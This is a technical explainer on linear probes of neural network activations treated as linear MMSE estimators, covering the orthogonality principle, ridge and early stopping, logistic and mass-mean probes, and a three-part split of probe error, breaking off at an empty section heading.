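# Linear probes as linear MMSE estimators: using residuals to find out why a probe failed

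## Probes, best linear estimates and the orthogonality principle

A linear probe uses a linear formula to predict a variable from the internal numbers of a neural network. Researchers fit probes to find out whether a network holds information about a concept, such as a date or a location, and at which stage of its processing. If a probe predicts well, a linear formula can extract that information. A poor prediction is harder to interpret. The network may hold no information about the concept, it may hold the information in a form that no linear formula can use, or the fitting may have gone wrong. Signal processing, the branch of engineering that recovers quantities from noisy measurements, has a theory of the best possible linear prediction. One of its results, the orthogonality principle, gives a property that the errors of such a prediction must have, and a researcher can check whether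 the errors of a disappointing probe have it.

### What a probe computes

A network works in layers. At each layer, and in a language model at each position in the text, it produces a vector of d numbers, the activations, written a. In Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, d is 4,096. The variable to predict is the target T, whose values come from labels. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

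prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b = wᵀa + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions come close to T on labelled examples, without changing the network. The residual is T minus the prediction.

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, since the network computes the later layer from the earlier. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the image, the error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The information therefore becomes easier for a linear formula to extract with depth. Probes are kept simple so that they measure this change,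 since a powerful enough predictor could do the network's remaining work by itself. Alain and Bengio trained their probes as classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, but the theory below concerns probes that predict a number and are trained to minimize squared error.

Birth years make a convenient example. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B when Karl Popper was born, recorded its correct answer, 1902, and saved the activations at the last token of his name. They did the same for 1,000 well-known people and fitted a linear predictor from the activations to the model's answers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, set up a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts, but used each person's true birth year as the target. With this target, if the model encodes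 the wrong birth year, a probe that recovers that year perfectly still leaves a residual.

E[·] is the average over the whole population of inputs from which the examples come. The mean squared error of a prediction is E[(T − prediction)²]. The variance of T, Var(T), is the mean squared error of always predicting its average, E[T]. The covariance of two variables X and Y is E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])], which is positive when they tend to lie above their averages together. Two variables are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero. The covariances between activation coordinates form a d-by-d matrix, Σ. The covariances of each coordinate with the target form a vector of d numbers, c, called the cross-covariance. Replacing the target with the residual gives the residual's cross-covariance with the activations.

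R² is the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / Var(T)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and on new data it can fall below 0. Heinzerling and Inui reached 0.91 for birth year but only 0.43 for the elevation of places. R² measures error relative to the spread of the target, so a high value can accompany errors that look large. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed Llama-2-7B for the year in which historical figures died and got an R² of 0.78 with a median error of 95 years. The figures span nearly 2,800 years, so placing someone in roughly the right century is enough to score well. A probe can also reach a middling R² without a language model. Barenholtz got 0.42 to 0.57 on the same task from static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers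 that summarise which words occur together in text.

### The best estimate and the best linear estimate

How well could any predictor do? Suppose first that no activations are available and the prediction has to be a constant k. Its mean squared error is Var(T) + (E[T] − k)², which is smallest when k is the average of T. Now suppose the activations take some particular value. The same argument applies within the group of inputs that share this value, and the best prediction is the average of T within the group. Doing this for every value gives the conditional mean,

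m(a) = E[T | a],

and since it is the best choice at each value of a, it is also the best on average. This is the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator, and no function of the activations, however complicated, has a lower mean squared error. When T is a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0, m(a) is the probability of a yes.

The trouble is that computing m requires the full joint distribution of target and activations, which nobody has for 4,096 dimensions. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Estimation with Minimum Mean Square Error*, describe the usual way out, which is to look only among weighted sums of the measurements plus a constant. The winner within this smaller class is the linear MMSE estimator. Finding it is a matter of calculus. The quantity to minimise is

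J(w, b) = E[(T − wᵀa − b)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives E[T − wᵀa − b] = 0, so b = E[T] − wᵀE[a]. The constant makes the average prediction equal the average target. With this value of b in place, the gradient with respect to the weights is −2(c − Σw), and setting it to zero gives

Σw = c, hence w = Σ⁻¹c.

Statisticians call Σw = c the normal equations. The error J is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the solution is a minimum. Written out in full, the linear MMSE estimator is

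ℓ(a) = E[T] + cᵀΣ⁻¹(a − E[a]).

The best linear estimate depends only on means and covariances. *Mean-Square Estimation* (Makowski, 2017) shows that the normal equations have a solution even when the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, for example when some coordinates duplicate others. More than one set of weights then solves the equations, but all of them give the same predictions.

With a single coordinate, the weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. With several, the factor Σ⁻¹ also accounts for the covariance between coordinates, so a coordinate can have a large weight without covarying with the target. For example, suppose a₁ = T + N and a₂ = N, where N is noise unrelated to the target T. The second coordinate has zero covariance with T, but the best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting a₂ from a₁ removes the noise and leaves T exactly. If every coordinate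 has zero covariance with the target, all the weights are zero and the best linear estimate is the constant E[T].

Researchers who fit probes to numerical targets have a similar aim but work from a finite sample. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied how Llama-2 models encode coordinates and dates by fitting probes that minimised squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Their formula for the weights is Σ⁻¹c with sample sums in place of averages and an extra term from the penalty. Because of the finite sample and the penalty, a fitted probe can differ considerably from ℓ.

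### Errors at right angles

The orthogonality principle is easiest to understand geometrically. We can treat random variables with finite variance as vectors, with E[XY] as the inner product of X and Y. The length of a vector is then its root-mean-square value, and the distance between T and a prediction is the root of the mean squared error. The linear functions of the activations form a subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. The closest point on a plane to a point outside it is the foot of the perpendicular. In the same way, the best linear estimate is the projection of T onto the subspace, and the residual is orthogonal to every linear function of the activations.

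By the orthogonality principle, a linear function ℓ(a) has the lowest mean squared error among linear functions exactly when its residual r = T − ℓ(a) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every activation coordinate. The residual is then also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the coordinates.

The proof is short. Suppose r has this property, and let g(a) be any rival linear function. Then T − g = r + (ℓ − g). The difference ℓ − g is itself a linear function of the activations, so E[r(ℓ − g)] = 0, and squaring and averaging gives

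E[(T − g)²] = E[r²] + E[(ℓ − g)²].

If the residual r satisfies E[rh] = 0 for every linear function h(a), no other linear estimate has a lower mean squared error. Conversely, if E[rh] is not zero for some h, adding t·h to the estimate, with t = E[rh]/E[h²], lowers the mean squared error by E[rh]²/E[h²], so the estimate was not the best.

The converse is more useful when a probe has failed. If the residual correlates with the activations, a better linear predictor exists, and the last expression gives the gain from a correction along h. For a probe with arbitrary weights w, the cross-covariance of the residual with the activations is c − Σw, which is zero only when the weights solve the normal equations. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) applies linear MMSE estimation to language models and draws the same conclusion, that no linear adjustment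 can reduce the error further once it is orthogonal to the inputs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses the equations in the reverse direction, for a probe that predicts a network's activations from the underlying variables.

The principle is much stronger for the conditional mean. The residual T − m(a) is uncorrelated with every finite-variance function h(a) of the activations, including squares, products, thresholds and the output of another neural network. This is because, at a fixed value of a, h(a) is a fixed number and T − m(a) averages zero by the definition of m, so their product averages zero there, and therefore overall. As TU Berlin's *LMMSE Estimation* points out, the residual of ℓ can still be correlated with nonlinear functions of the activations. This difference will later help us tell some kinds of probe failure apart.

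Right angles bring Pythagoras with them. Because the residual is uncorrelated with the prediction, the variance of the target splits in two:

Var(T) = Var(ℓ(a)) + E[r²]

For the linear MMSE estimator, R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the target, or cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(T). With one coordinate, this is the squared correlation between the activation and the target. The target's variance splits the same way for the conditional mean. Dufour (2008) writes it as the variance of the conditional mean plus the average variance that remains once the measurements are known.

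### The Gaussian case, and others

Some numbers help here. Suppose that birth years in a population follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 1950 and variance 400, a standard deviation of 20 years. A single activation equals the birth year plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 100. The variance of the activation is 500 and its covariance with the birth year is 400, so the weight is 400/500 = 0.8 and

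ℓ(a) = 1950 + 0.8(a − 1950).

An activation of 1980 yields an estimate of 1974, which is closer to the average because part of any extreme reading is probably noise. Ignoring the activation gives a mean squared error of 400, using it directly as the estimate gives 100, and the linear MMSE estimator gives 80. The predictions have variance 0.64 × 500 = 320, and by the Pythagorean theorem this and the error of 80 add up to the total variance of 400. R² is therefore 320/400 = 0.8.

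The residual is 0.2 times the birth year's deviation from 1950, minus 0.8 times the noise. Its covariance with the activation is 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 100 = 0, as orthogonality requires, but its covariance with the birth year is 80. The estimator places people born early somewhat too late and people born late somewhat too early. Every imperfect best estimate does this, because the residual is part of the target. A plot of residuals against the target will therefore slope even when the probe is as good as it can be.

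In this example the best linear estimate is also the best estimate of any kind, because the target and activations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. The residual and the activations are then jointly Gaussian too, and for such variables zero correlation implies independence. The average of the residual is therefore zero whatever the activations are, so E[T | a] = ℓ(a). This can fail when the variables are Gaussian separately but not jointly. For example, let a be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let T equal a when a lies between −1 and 1, and −a otherwise. By symmetry T is also Gaussian, and a determines it completely, yet the best linear estimate explains only about 36% of its variance.

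Oppenheim and Verghese work through an example where the best linear estimate differs less from the conditional mean. The angle of an antenna is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the measurement x is the angle plus noise uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. Guessing the average angle gives a mean squared error of 1/3. The best linear estimate, x/5, reduces this to 4/15, and the conditional mean reduces it to 1/4, so allowing nonlinear functions raises R² from 0.20 to 0.25. The conditional mean is zero for measurements between −1 and 1, which leave every angle equally likely. It then climbs to 1 at x = 3, where the angle can only be 1 but the linear estimate is 0.6.

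The same example shows that uncorrelated does not mean independent. The residual of the conditional mean has variance 1/3 when the measurement falls in the middle range and 0 at the extremes, so its spread depends on x even though its average does not. For this reason, TU Berlin's *The Orthogonality Principle* warns against treating such a residual as plain noise. Similarly, a birth-year probe might be accurate for famous people and inaccurate for obscure ones while its residual stays uncorrelated with every function of the activations.

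The gap is wider for the linear estimator. Let a be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let T = a². The covariance of a and T is E[a³] = 0, so the best linear estimate of T is the constant 1 and R² is 0. The residual, a² − 1, satisfies the linear orthogonality condition even though it can be computed exactly from a.

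## When a trained probe is the linear MMSE estimator

The linear MMSE estimator ℓ depends on the means and covariances of a whole population, whereas a trained probe depends on a finite set of labelled examples, a loss function and an optimiser. The two are the same, up to sampling error, if the researcher trains the probe to convergence with squared loss, includes the constant b, puts no penalty on the weights, uses many more examples than the activations have coordinates, and evaluates the probe on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

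Many published probes break at least one of these conditions. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) describes a probe that reads the position of a moving dot from 512 activations. The probe uses squared loss but has no constant, and its training stops after 30 passes through the data. The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) include a logistic regression that minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. We can calculate how each departure changes the weights, and most of them leave the residual correlated with the activations.

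### The constant and the sample size

A probe without a constant must predict zero when every activation is zero. Minimising its squared error makes E[ra] zero but not E[r], so the residual's covariance with the activations is −E[r]E[a]. In the earlier birth-year example, where the activation and the target both average 1950, leaving out the constant raises the best weight from 0.8 to almost 1 and the mean squared error from 80 to 100. Subtracting the averages from the activations and the target before fitting works as well as including a constant.

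If the probe has a constant term and is trained to full convergence without a penalty, its weights solve the normal equations with sample covariances in place of population covariances. The training residuals are then uncorrelated with the training activations for any labels, even shuffled ones. Held-out examples are therefore needed to check whether the weights also come close to solving the population equations.

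How close they come depends on the ratio of coordinates to examples, d/n. Let σ² be the mean squared error of ℓ, and suppose that the activations are Gaussian and the residual of ℓ is independent of them. By a standard result, an unpenalised probe then has an average squared error of about σ²(1 − d/n) on its training examples and about σ²/(1 − d/n) on new ones. The birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues fit this pattern closely. With 4,096 coordinates and 80% of 8,000 prompts for training, d/n is 0.64. The target had variance 1, and the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out prompts. Dividing 0.05 by 0.36 and multiplying 0.38 by 0.36 both give a σ² of about 0.14. When they trained on all 8,000 prompts, d/n was 0.51, and the training error of 0.067 gives about the same σ². If the assumptions are roughly right, the best linear estimate of birth year from these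 activations has an R² of about 0.86. The trained probe reached only 0.62 on new prompts, and much of its error came from having too few examples.

As d/n approaches 1, the training error falls to zero and the held-out error grows without limit. Once there are more coordinates than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*. Random labels can be fitted perfectly too, so the zero training residuals and the training R² of 1 do not depend on what the network encodes. A common choice is the perfect fit with the smallest weights, which ignores every direction in which the training examples do not vary. Its held-out error can fall again as d grows further past n, a pattern called double descent that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

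Heinzerling and Inui were in this position, with 1,000 people and 5,120 activations for each person's name. They used partial least squares, which first reduces the activations to a few directions chosen for their covariance with the target.

### What a ridge penalty does

The usual remedy for too few examples is ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated in the sample.

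Because of this, the squared error has no cross terms between the weights, and the fit splits into d separate problems. Take one principal direction. Let zᵢ be the coordinate of example i along it and tᵢ the target, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w along this direction minimises

Σᵢ(w·zᵢ − tᵢ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σᵢzᵢ² + λ) = Σᵢzᵢtᵢ. After division by n, this becomes

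w = g / (s + λ/n),

where g is the covariance of the coordinate with the target and s is its variance. Emneby and colleagues derive the same formula. Without a penalty the weight would be g/s, so ridge multiplies it by s/(s + λ/n). If λ/n is 10, a direction with variance 500 keeps 98% of its weight and a direction with variance 1 keeps 9%. Suppose that the target is simply the coordinate along the direction with variance 1. A linear formula can then read it perfectly, but the ridge probe has an R² of only 0.17.

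In their experiment on Llama-2-7B, they selected a penalty λ of 10,000 for 8,000 prompts, so λ/n is 1.25. This halves the weight along a direction with variance 1.25. The activations' largest principal direction has a variance of 25,570, so the penalty barely shrinks the weight along it.

The formula also gives the covariance between the training residual and the coordinate, which is g − sw = (λ/n)w. Collecting all the directions gives

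c − Σw = (λ/n)w.

A ridge probe's training residual is thus correlated with the activations by construction, and its cross-covariance vector points the same way as the weights.

There is another way to read the ridge weights. Add noise to the activations, independent of everything else, with variance λ/n in every coordinate. The covariance matrix becomes Σ + (λ/n)I, where I is the identity matrix, and the cross-covariance with the target is still c. The normal equations for these noisy activations are

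(Σ + (λ/n)I)w = c,

and their solution is the ridge probe. Ridge regression is therefore the linear MMSE estimator for a noisier version of the activations. Signal processing has long used the same trick. TU Berlin's notes call it diagonal loading and recommend it when the covariance matrix is nearly singular. Hastie runs the argument the other way and approximates a ridge fit by training without a penalty on many noisy copies of each example. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) reports simulations in which a ridge penalty acts like noise whose standard deviation grows with the square root of the penalty.

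However, the probe still runs on the clean activations, so it shrinks its estimates too much. In the birth-year example, the noise had variance 100. Setting λ/n to 300 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5, which would be right for noise with variance 400, and raises the mean squared error from 80 to 125.

Those figures assume we know the true covariances. In a finite sample, a direction that has no covariance with the target will still show some by chance. If the target has standard deviation σ_T, the typical unpenalised weight along such a direction is σ_T/√(ns), which is very large when s is small. The penalty suppresses these weights. For the Llama-2-7B probes it lowered the held-out error from 0.38 to 0.28, still about twice the 0.14 estimated above for ℓ. Emneby and colleagues chose this penalty for its effect when they edited the activations along the probe's direction, so a penalty chosen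 for prediction might lower the error further.

### Stopping early

Stopping an optimiser too soon has much the same effect as adding a penalty. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) study gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero weights. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), the weight along a principal direction with variance s is the unpenalised weight multiplied by 1 − exp(−ts), so directions with low variance take longest to fit. Training for time t resembles a ridge fit with λ/n = 1/t, and they prove that the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge fit.

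Gradient descent can take a very long time to converge. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, give the condition under which it reaches the exact solution. Without a penalty, the step size must be below 2 divided by the largest variance. If the largest variance is 25,570, as found in Llama-2-7B, a direction with variance 0.02 would need over 600,000 steps to reach 63% of its final weight. This formula does not apply to Adam, the optimiser in the moving-dot experiment, because Adam adjusts the step size for each coordinate, but a fixed number of passes does not guarantee convergence with Adam either. Solving the normal equations directly removes the need for an optimiser to converge. Peng and colleagues do this for ridge probes, and when examples are scarce they solve an equivalent system with one equation per example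 instead of one per coordinate.

The gradient is −2 times the cross-covariance between the residual and the activations, so if training stops while the gradient is still large, the training residual will still be correlated with the activations.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we replace the activations a with Ma + k, where M is an invertible matrix and k is a fixed vector. The covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ and the cross-covariance becomes Mc. The normal equations then give new weights, (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, but the predictions stay the same. Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that probes should have this property because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. They prove that, under standard conditions, if two networks give identical output scores, such a change of coordinates maps one network's final-layer activations to the other's.

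Ridge predictions do depend on the coordinates, because ridge penalizes the sum of squared weights, which depends on them. In the example where the target was a coordinate with variance 1, multiplying that coordinate by 10 raises its variance to 100. With the same penalty, R² rises from 0.17 to 0.99, although the activations carry the same information.

Researchers often standardise the activations first, as in the logistic probes of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, so that every coordinate has variance 1. This makes the units of each coordinate irrelevant, but the coordinates remain correlated, so some directions still have much more variance than others. Whitening transforms the activations so that their covariance matrix is the identity. Every direction then has variance 1, and ridge multiplies all the unpenalised weights by the same factor,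 1/(1 + λ/n). The probe therefore has the same direction as the unpenalised fit, including the sampling noise in that direction. For this reason, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, whiten with an adjusted estimate of the covariance matrix that inflates poorly measured directions less.

### New data

The weights Σ⁻¹c are specific to one distribution of inputs. On new data with covariance matrix Σ′ and cross-covariance c′, the residual's cross-covariance is c′ − Σ′w, which usually is not zero. Let ℓ′ be the best linear estimate on the new data. Its residual is uncorrelated with every linear function of the activations there, including the old probe's prediction ℓ. It follows that

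corr(ℓ, T) = corr(ℓ, ℓ′) × corr(ℓ′, T).

A trained probe can therefore do badly on new data because the activations there carry less linear information about the target, or because its weights are no longer optimal for that data.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) study the factor corr(ℓ, ℓ′) for classifiers. Their similarity measure is the correlation between two probes' outputs on a given dataset. They trained logistic probes on ten datasets about truthfulness, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probes ranked positive examples above negative ones, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine between the weight vectors, which ignores how the activations vary.

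A high R² on the training distribution does not reliably predict a high R² on other data. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* includes a simulation with an untrained, randomly weighted network. On the training distribution, a linear probe recovered the two variables behind the input almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Outside that distribution, the probe's R² reached a similar level only in much wider networks.

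### Cross-entropy

Most probes for yes-or-no concepts are logistic regressions. Their prediction is a probability,

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀa − b)),

and training minimises the cross-entropy, −E[T log p + (1 − T) log(1 − p)], with T coded as 1 or 0. The derivative with respect to b is −E[T − p], and the derivatives with respect to the weights are −E[(T − p)a]. At the minimum both are zero. The label minus the predicted probability therefore has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every activation coordinate, just like the residual of ℓ.

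Computer scientists who study fairness call this property multiaccuracy. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) derives it for both squared loss and logistic regression from the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) extends it to a wider family of losses and points out that the size of the gradient equals the size of the violation. The effect of penalties is similar to that under squared loss. Adding τ times the sum of squared weights to the average cross-entropy leaves a cross-covariance of 2τw. If the penalty is instead ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, no coordinate's covariance with the residual can exceed ε, a bound that *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) uses in a proof.

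A researcher can therefore run the linear residual check on a logistic probe. If T − p is correlated with the activations on held-out data, other weights would give a lower cross-entropy. But the logistic probe is a different estimator from ℓ. Suppose a single activation is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with mean 2 in one and −2 in the other. The best linear estimate of the class has an R² of 0.80. The logistic probe has a higher R², 0.93, because here p(a) is the true probability of the class and hence the conditional mean. Since p is a nonlinear function of the activations, T − p can be correlated with p even when it is uncorrelated with the activations. The Pythagorean split of the variance then fails, and R² no longer equals the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the target.

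If a linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data, no finite weights minimise logistic regression's cross-entropy, because scaling up that boundary's weights always lowers it. Such a boundary nearly always exists when there are no more examples than coordinates. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probe's direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

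Holstege and colleagues show that this classifier favours directions with high variance. In their synthetic example, one coordinate tracks the label and another, with a larger scale, tracks an irrelevant attribute that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. A logistic probe relied heavily on the attribute's coordinate, but after whitening it relied mostly on the label's. They also calculate the weights that the whitened max-margin classifier approaches as the numbers of examples and coordinates grow together. For these two coordinates, the limits are exactly the linear MMSE weights given by the normal equations.

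### The difference of class means

Some researchers skip the optimisation and use the difference Δ between the two classes' average activations as the probe's direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this a mass-mean probe. If the classes are equally common and the labels are 1 and −1, the cross-covariance c is Δ/2. The squared-loss probe then has weights Σ⁻¹c = Σ⁻¹Δ/2, so its direction differs from the mass-mean probe's only through the factor Σ⁻¹. If the activations are whitened, Σ is the identity and the squared-loss weights are Δ/2, as Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*.

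Without whitening, a mass-mean probe can differ greatly from the squared-loss probe. In the earlier example, a₁ is the target plus noise and a₂ is the noise alone. The class means differ only in a₁, so the mass-mean probe gives a₂ zero weight and keeps all the noise, while the squared-loss probe subtracts a₂ to remove it. A ridge probe's direction also approaches the difference of means as its penalty grows.

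*The Geometry of Truth* also gives a corrected version that multiplies Δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes, Σ_W. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936, and it has the same direction as the squared-loss probe. To see why, note that for equally common classes Σ = Σ_W + ¼ΔΔᵀ. Applying Σ to the vector Σ_W⁻¹Δ gives

Δ + ¼Δ(ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ),

which is a multiple of Δ and so of c. The vector Σ_W⁻¹Δ therefore solves the normal equations up to a scale factor.

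Logistic probes seem to come close to this direction in practice. Ying and colleagues state their theory for Fisher's direction but used logistic probes instead, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they used differences of means, the share of variation explained fell from 98% to 79%. The choice may matter less for plain classification, since *The Geometry of Truth* reports that mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression.

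### When no linear probe can beat a constant

If a squared-loss probe does no better than a constant, could a different loss succeed? For categorical targets, *LEACE* (2023) proves that it could not. The following statements are equivalent:

- Every activation coordinate has zero covariance with the indicator of every class (a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise).
- All the classes have the same average activations.
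- No linear predictor beats the best constant under any loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes squared loss, cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

The covariance of a coordinate with a class indicator is the probability of the class times the difference between the coordinate's average in the class and its overall average. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

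Now suppose that the class averages are equal, and take any linear predictor. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average prediction there. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction in a class is its prediction at the average activations, which is the same for every class. Always predicting this value therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

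Conversely, suppose a constant is optimal for every convex loss. Then a constant is optimal for cross-entropy, and the best one assigns each class its overall frequency. The gradient with respect to the weights must be zero at this constant. That gradient is, up to sign, the covariance between the activations and the class indicators, so the covariance is zero.

*LEACE* uses the theorem to erase concepts by making the smallest edit to the activations that removes the covariance. After this edit to the activations of BERT, a language model, logistic regression predicted a person's gender from their biography no better than chance. A nonlinear predictor might still have done better than chance.

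For numerical targets, the equivalence holds only under squared loss. Suppose the activation a is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When a is 1, the target T is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. When a is −1, T is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. T averages zero in both cases, so its covariance with a is zero and no linear function of a has a lower mean squared error than the constant 0. Under absolute error, however, the best constant has an average loss of 4/3, while predicting T = a has an average loss of 1, because the median of T depends on a.

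### The label and the network's own variable

Even a probe that meets all six conditions estimates the label, which may differ from the quantity that the network encodes. Let V be the network's own variable, for instance the birth year that it would give if asked, and let e = T − V be the label error. The cross-covariance of the activations with the label is their cross-covariance with V plus their cross-covariance with e, so the population weights are

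w = Σ⁻¹Cov(a, V) + Σ⁻¹Cov(a, e).

If the label error is uncorrelated with the activations, the second term is zero, and training on the faulty labels gives the same weights as training on V itself, apart from sampling error. If the error is also uncorrelated with V, R² falls, because the variance of the target grows by Var(e) while the variance of the predictions stays the same. In the birth-year example, the predictions had variance 320 and the target 400, for an R² of 0.80. Clerical errors of this kind in the recorded years, with variance 100, would lower R² to 0.64.

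Systematic disagreement does change the weights. Suppose that the network tends to give obscure people birth years that are too late, so that V = T + 10f, where f measures obscurity and has variance 1, and that the activations encode V and f in separate coordinates. A probe trained on true birth years will learn to compute V − 10f. Its R² is 1 and its residual is zero, although V is typically wrong by 10 years. A probe trained on the network's answers would give f no weight. The birth-year probes of Heinzerling and Inui and of Emneby and colleagues differ in this way, so they may have found different directions even where both predict well.

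With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes are systematic in this sense. If annotators flip each label with probability q, the flips lower true 1s and raise true 0s, so the error is negatively correlated with V and usually with the activations too. The cross-covariance with the recorded label is (1 − 2q) times the cross-covariance with V, so the squared-loss probe keeps its direction but its weights shrink by this factor. With equally common classes and 10% of the labels flipped, the weights are 80% and R² is 64% of what correct labels would give.

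## Three failures with the same low score

A linear probe can score poorly because the concept is absent, because its encoding is nonlinear, or because the probe missed a direction that carries it. More than one of these can be true at once, and under squared error their contributions add up exactly to the probe's error on new data. Discussions of failed probes tend to weigh only two explanations at a time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a linear probe can miss structure that is present in another form. For example, nonlinear probes recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ask whether a weak probe for social bias points to an unbiased model or an underpowered detector.

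### Splitting the error

Let p(a) = wᵀa + b be a fitted probe, with whatever weights its training produced. As before, ℓ is the best linear estimate and m is the conditional mean. The probe's residual is

T − p = (T − m) + (m − ℓ) + (ℓ − p).

Squaring this and averaging gives three squares and three cross terms. Orthogonality removes every cross term:

- E[(T − m)(m − ℓ)] = 0, because m − ℓ is a function of the activations and T − m is uncorrelated with all such functions.
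- E[(T − m)(ℓ − p)] = 0, because ℓ − p is also a function of the activations.
- E[(m − ℓ)(ℓ − p)] = 0, because m − ℓ equals (T − ℓ) − (T − m), and both of these are orthogonal to ℓ − p. For T − ℓ this works only because ℓ − p is linear.

The squares remain:

E[(T − p)²] = E[Var(T | a)] + E[(m − ℓ)²] + E[(ℓ − p)²].

E[Var(T | a)] is the average variance left in the target once the activations are known. No predictor can remove it, so we can call it the absent part of the error. The nonlinear part, E[(m − ℓ)²], is the mean squared gap between the conditional mean and the best linear estimate. The unlearned part, E[(ℓ − p)²], is the mean squared gap between the best linear estimate and the fitted probe. None of the three can be negative. Dividing each by Var(T) gives its share, and R² is 1 minus the sum of the shares. A concept is fully absent when the absent share is 1.

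Statisticians have long used the pieces of this result. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) sets the split of T − ℓ into T − m and m − ℓ as an exercise. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) calls these two terms the noise and the nonlinearity, and emphasizes that neither requires any assumption about how the data arose. The unlearned part comes from the earlier proof of the orthogonality principle, which showed that the mean squared error of any other linear probe exceeds that of ℓ by the mean squared distance between the two.

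The parts also have a direct meaning for the residual. Subtracting ℓ − p from the residual leaves T − ℓ, which is orthogonal to every linear function, so ℓ − p is the best linear estimate of the residual. If q is the residual's cross-covariance with the activations, the unlearned part is therefore

qᵀΣ⁻¹q + (E[T − p])²,

which is zero exactly when the residual has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every coordinate. This is what the linear residual check tests. Likewise, m − p is the conditional mean of the residual. Its mean square is the nonlinear part plus the unlearned part, so a nonlinear predictor of the residual picks up both.

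Linear fits alone can separate the unlearned part of a probe's error from the rest, but they cannot separate the absent part from the nonlinear part. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised birth-year probe had a held-out error of 0.38, of which about 0.24 was the unlearned part. A ridge penalty cut the unlearned part to about 0.14. The remaining 0.14 of the original error is the estimated error of ℓ, which is the sum of the absent and nonlinear parts.

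Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, made a related split for linear probes on 169 vision models, most of them trained without labels. They subtracted the errors of successively more constrained predictors, which works for any loss. Their representation usability component is large when the model's training did not make the classes linearly separable. It combines absence and nonlinearity, since both raise the error of even the best linear probe. Their probe generalization component is the error from training the probe on a finite number of labelled examples, which is one source of the unlearned part. Usability was the largest component in the best models until SimCLR, a training method from 2020, and probe generalization has been the largest since.

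With all the labels in the ImageNet dataset, a probe on one of their models, SwAV, reached 76% accuracy, and a probe on another, MSN, reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, the SwAV probe reached 37% and the MSN probe 63%. A researcher with few labels would have concluded that SwAV encodes the classes far less well, even though most of the difference came from the probe.

Dubois and colleagues used the training error to estimate the error of the best linear probe. That is reasonable with ImageNet, which has more than a million images. But the birth-year probes had only about 1.6 examples per coordinate, so this method would have given 0.05 instead of 0.14.

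### Three targets and two coordinates

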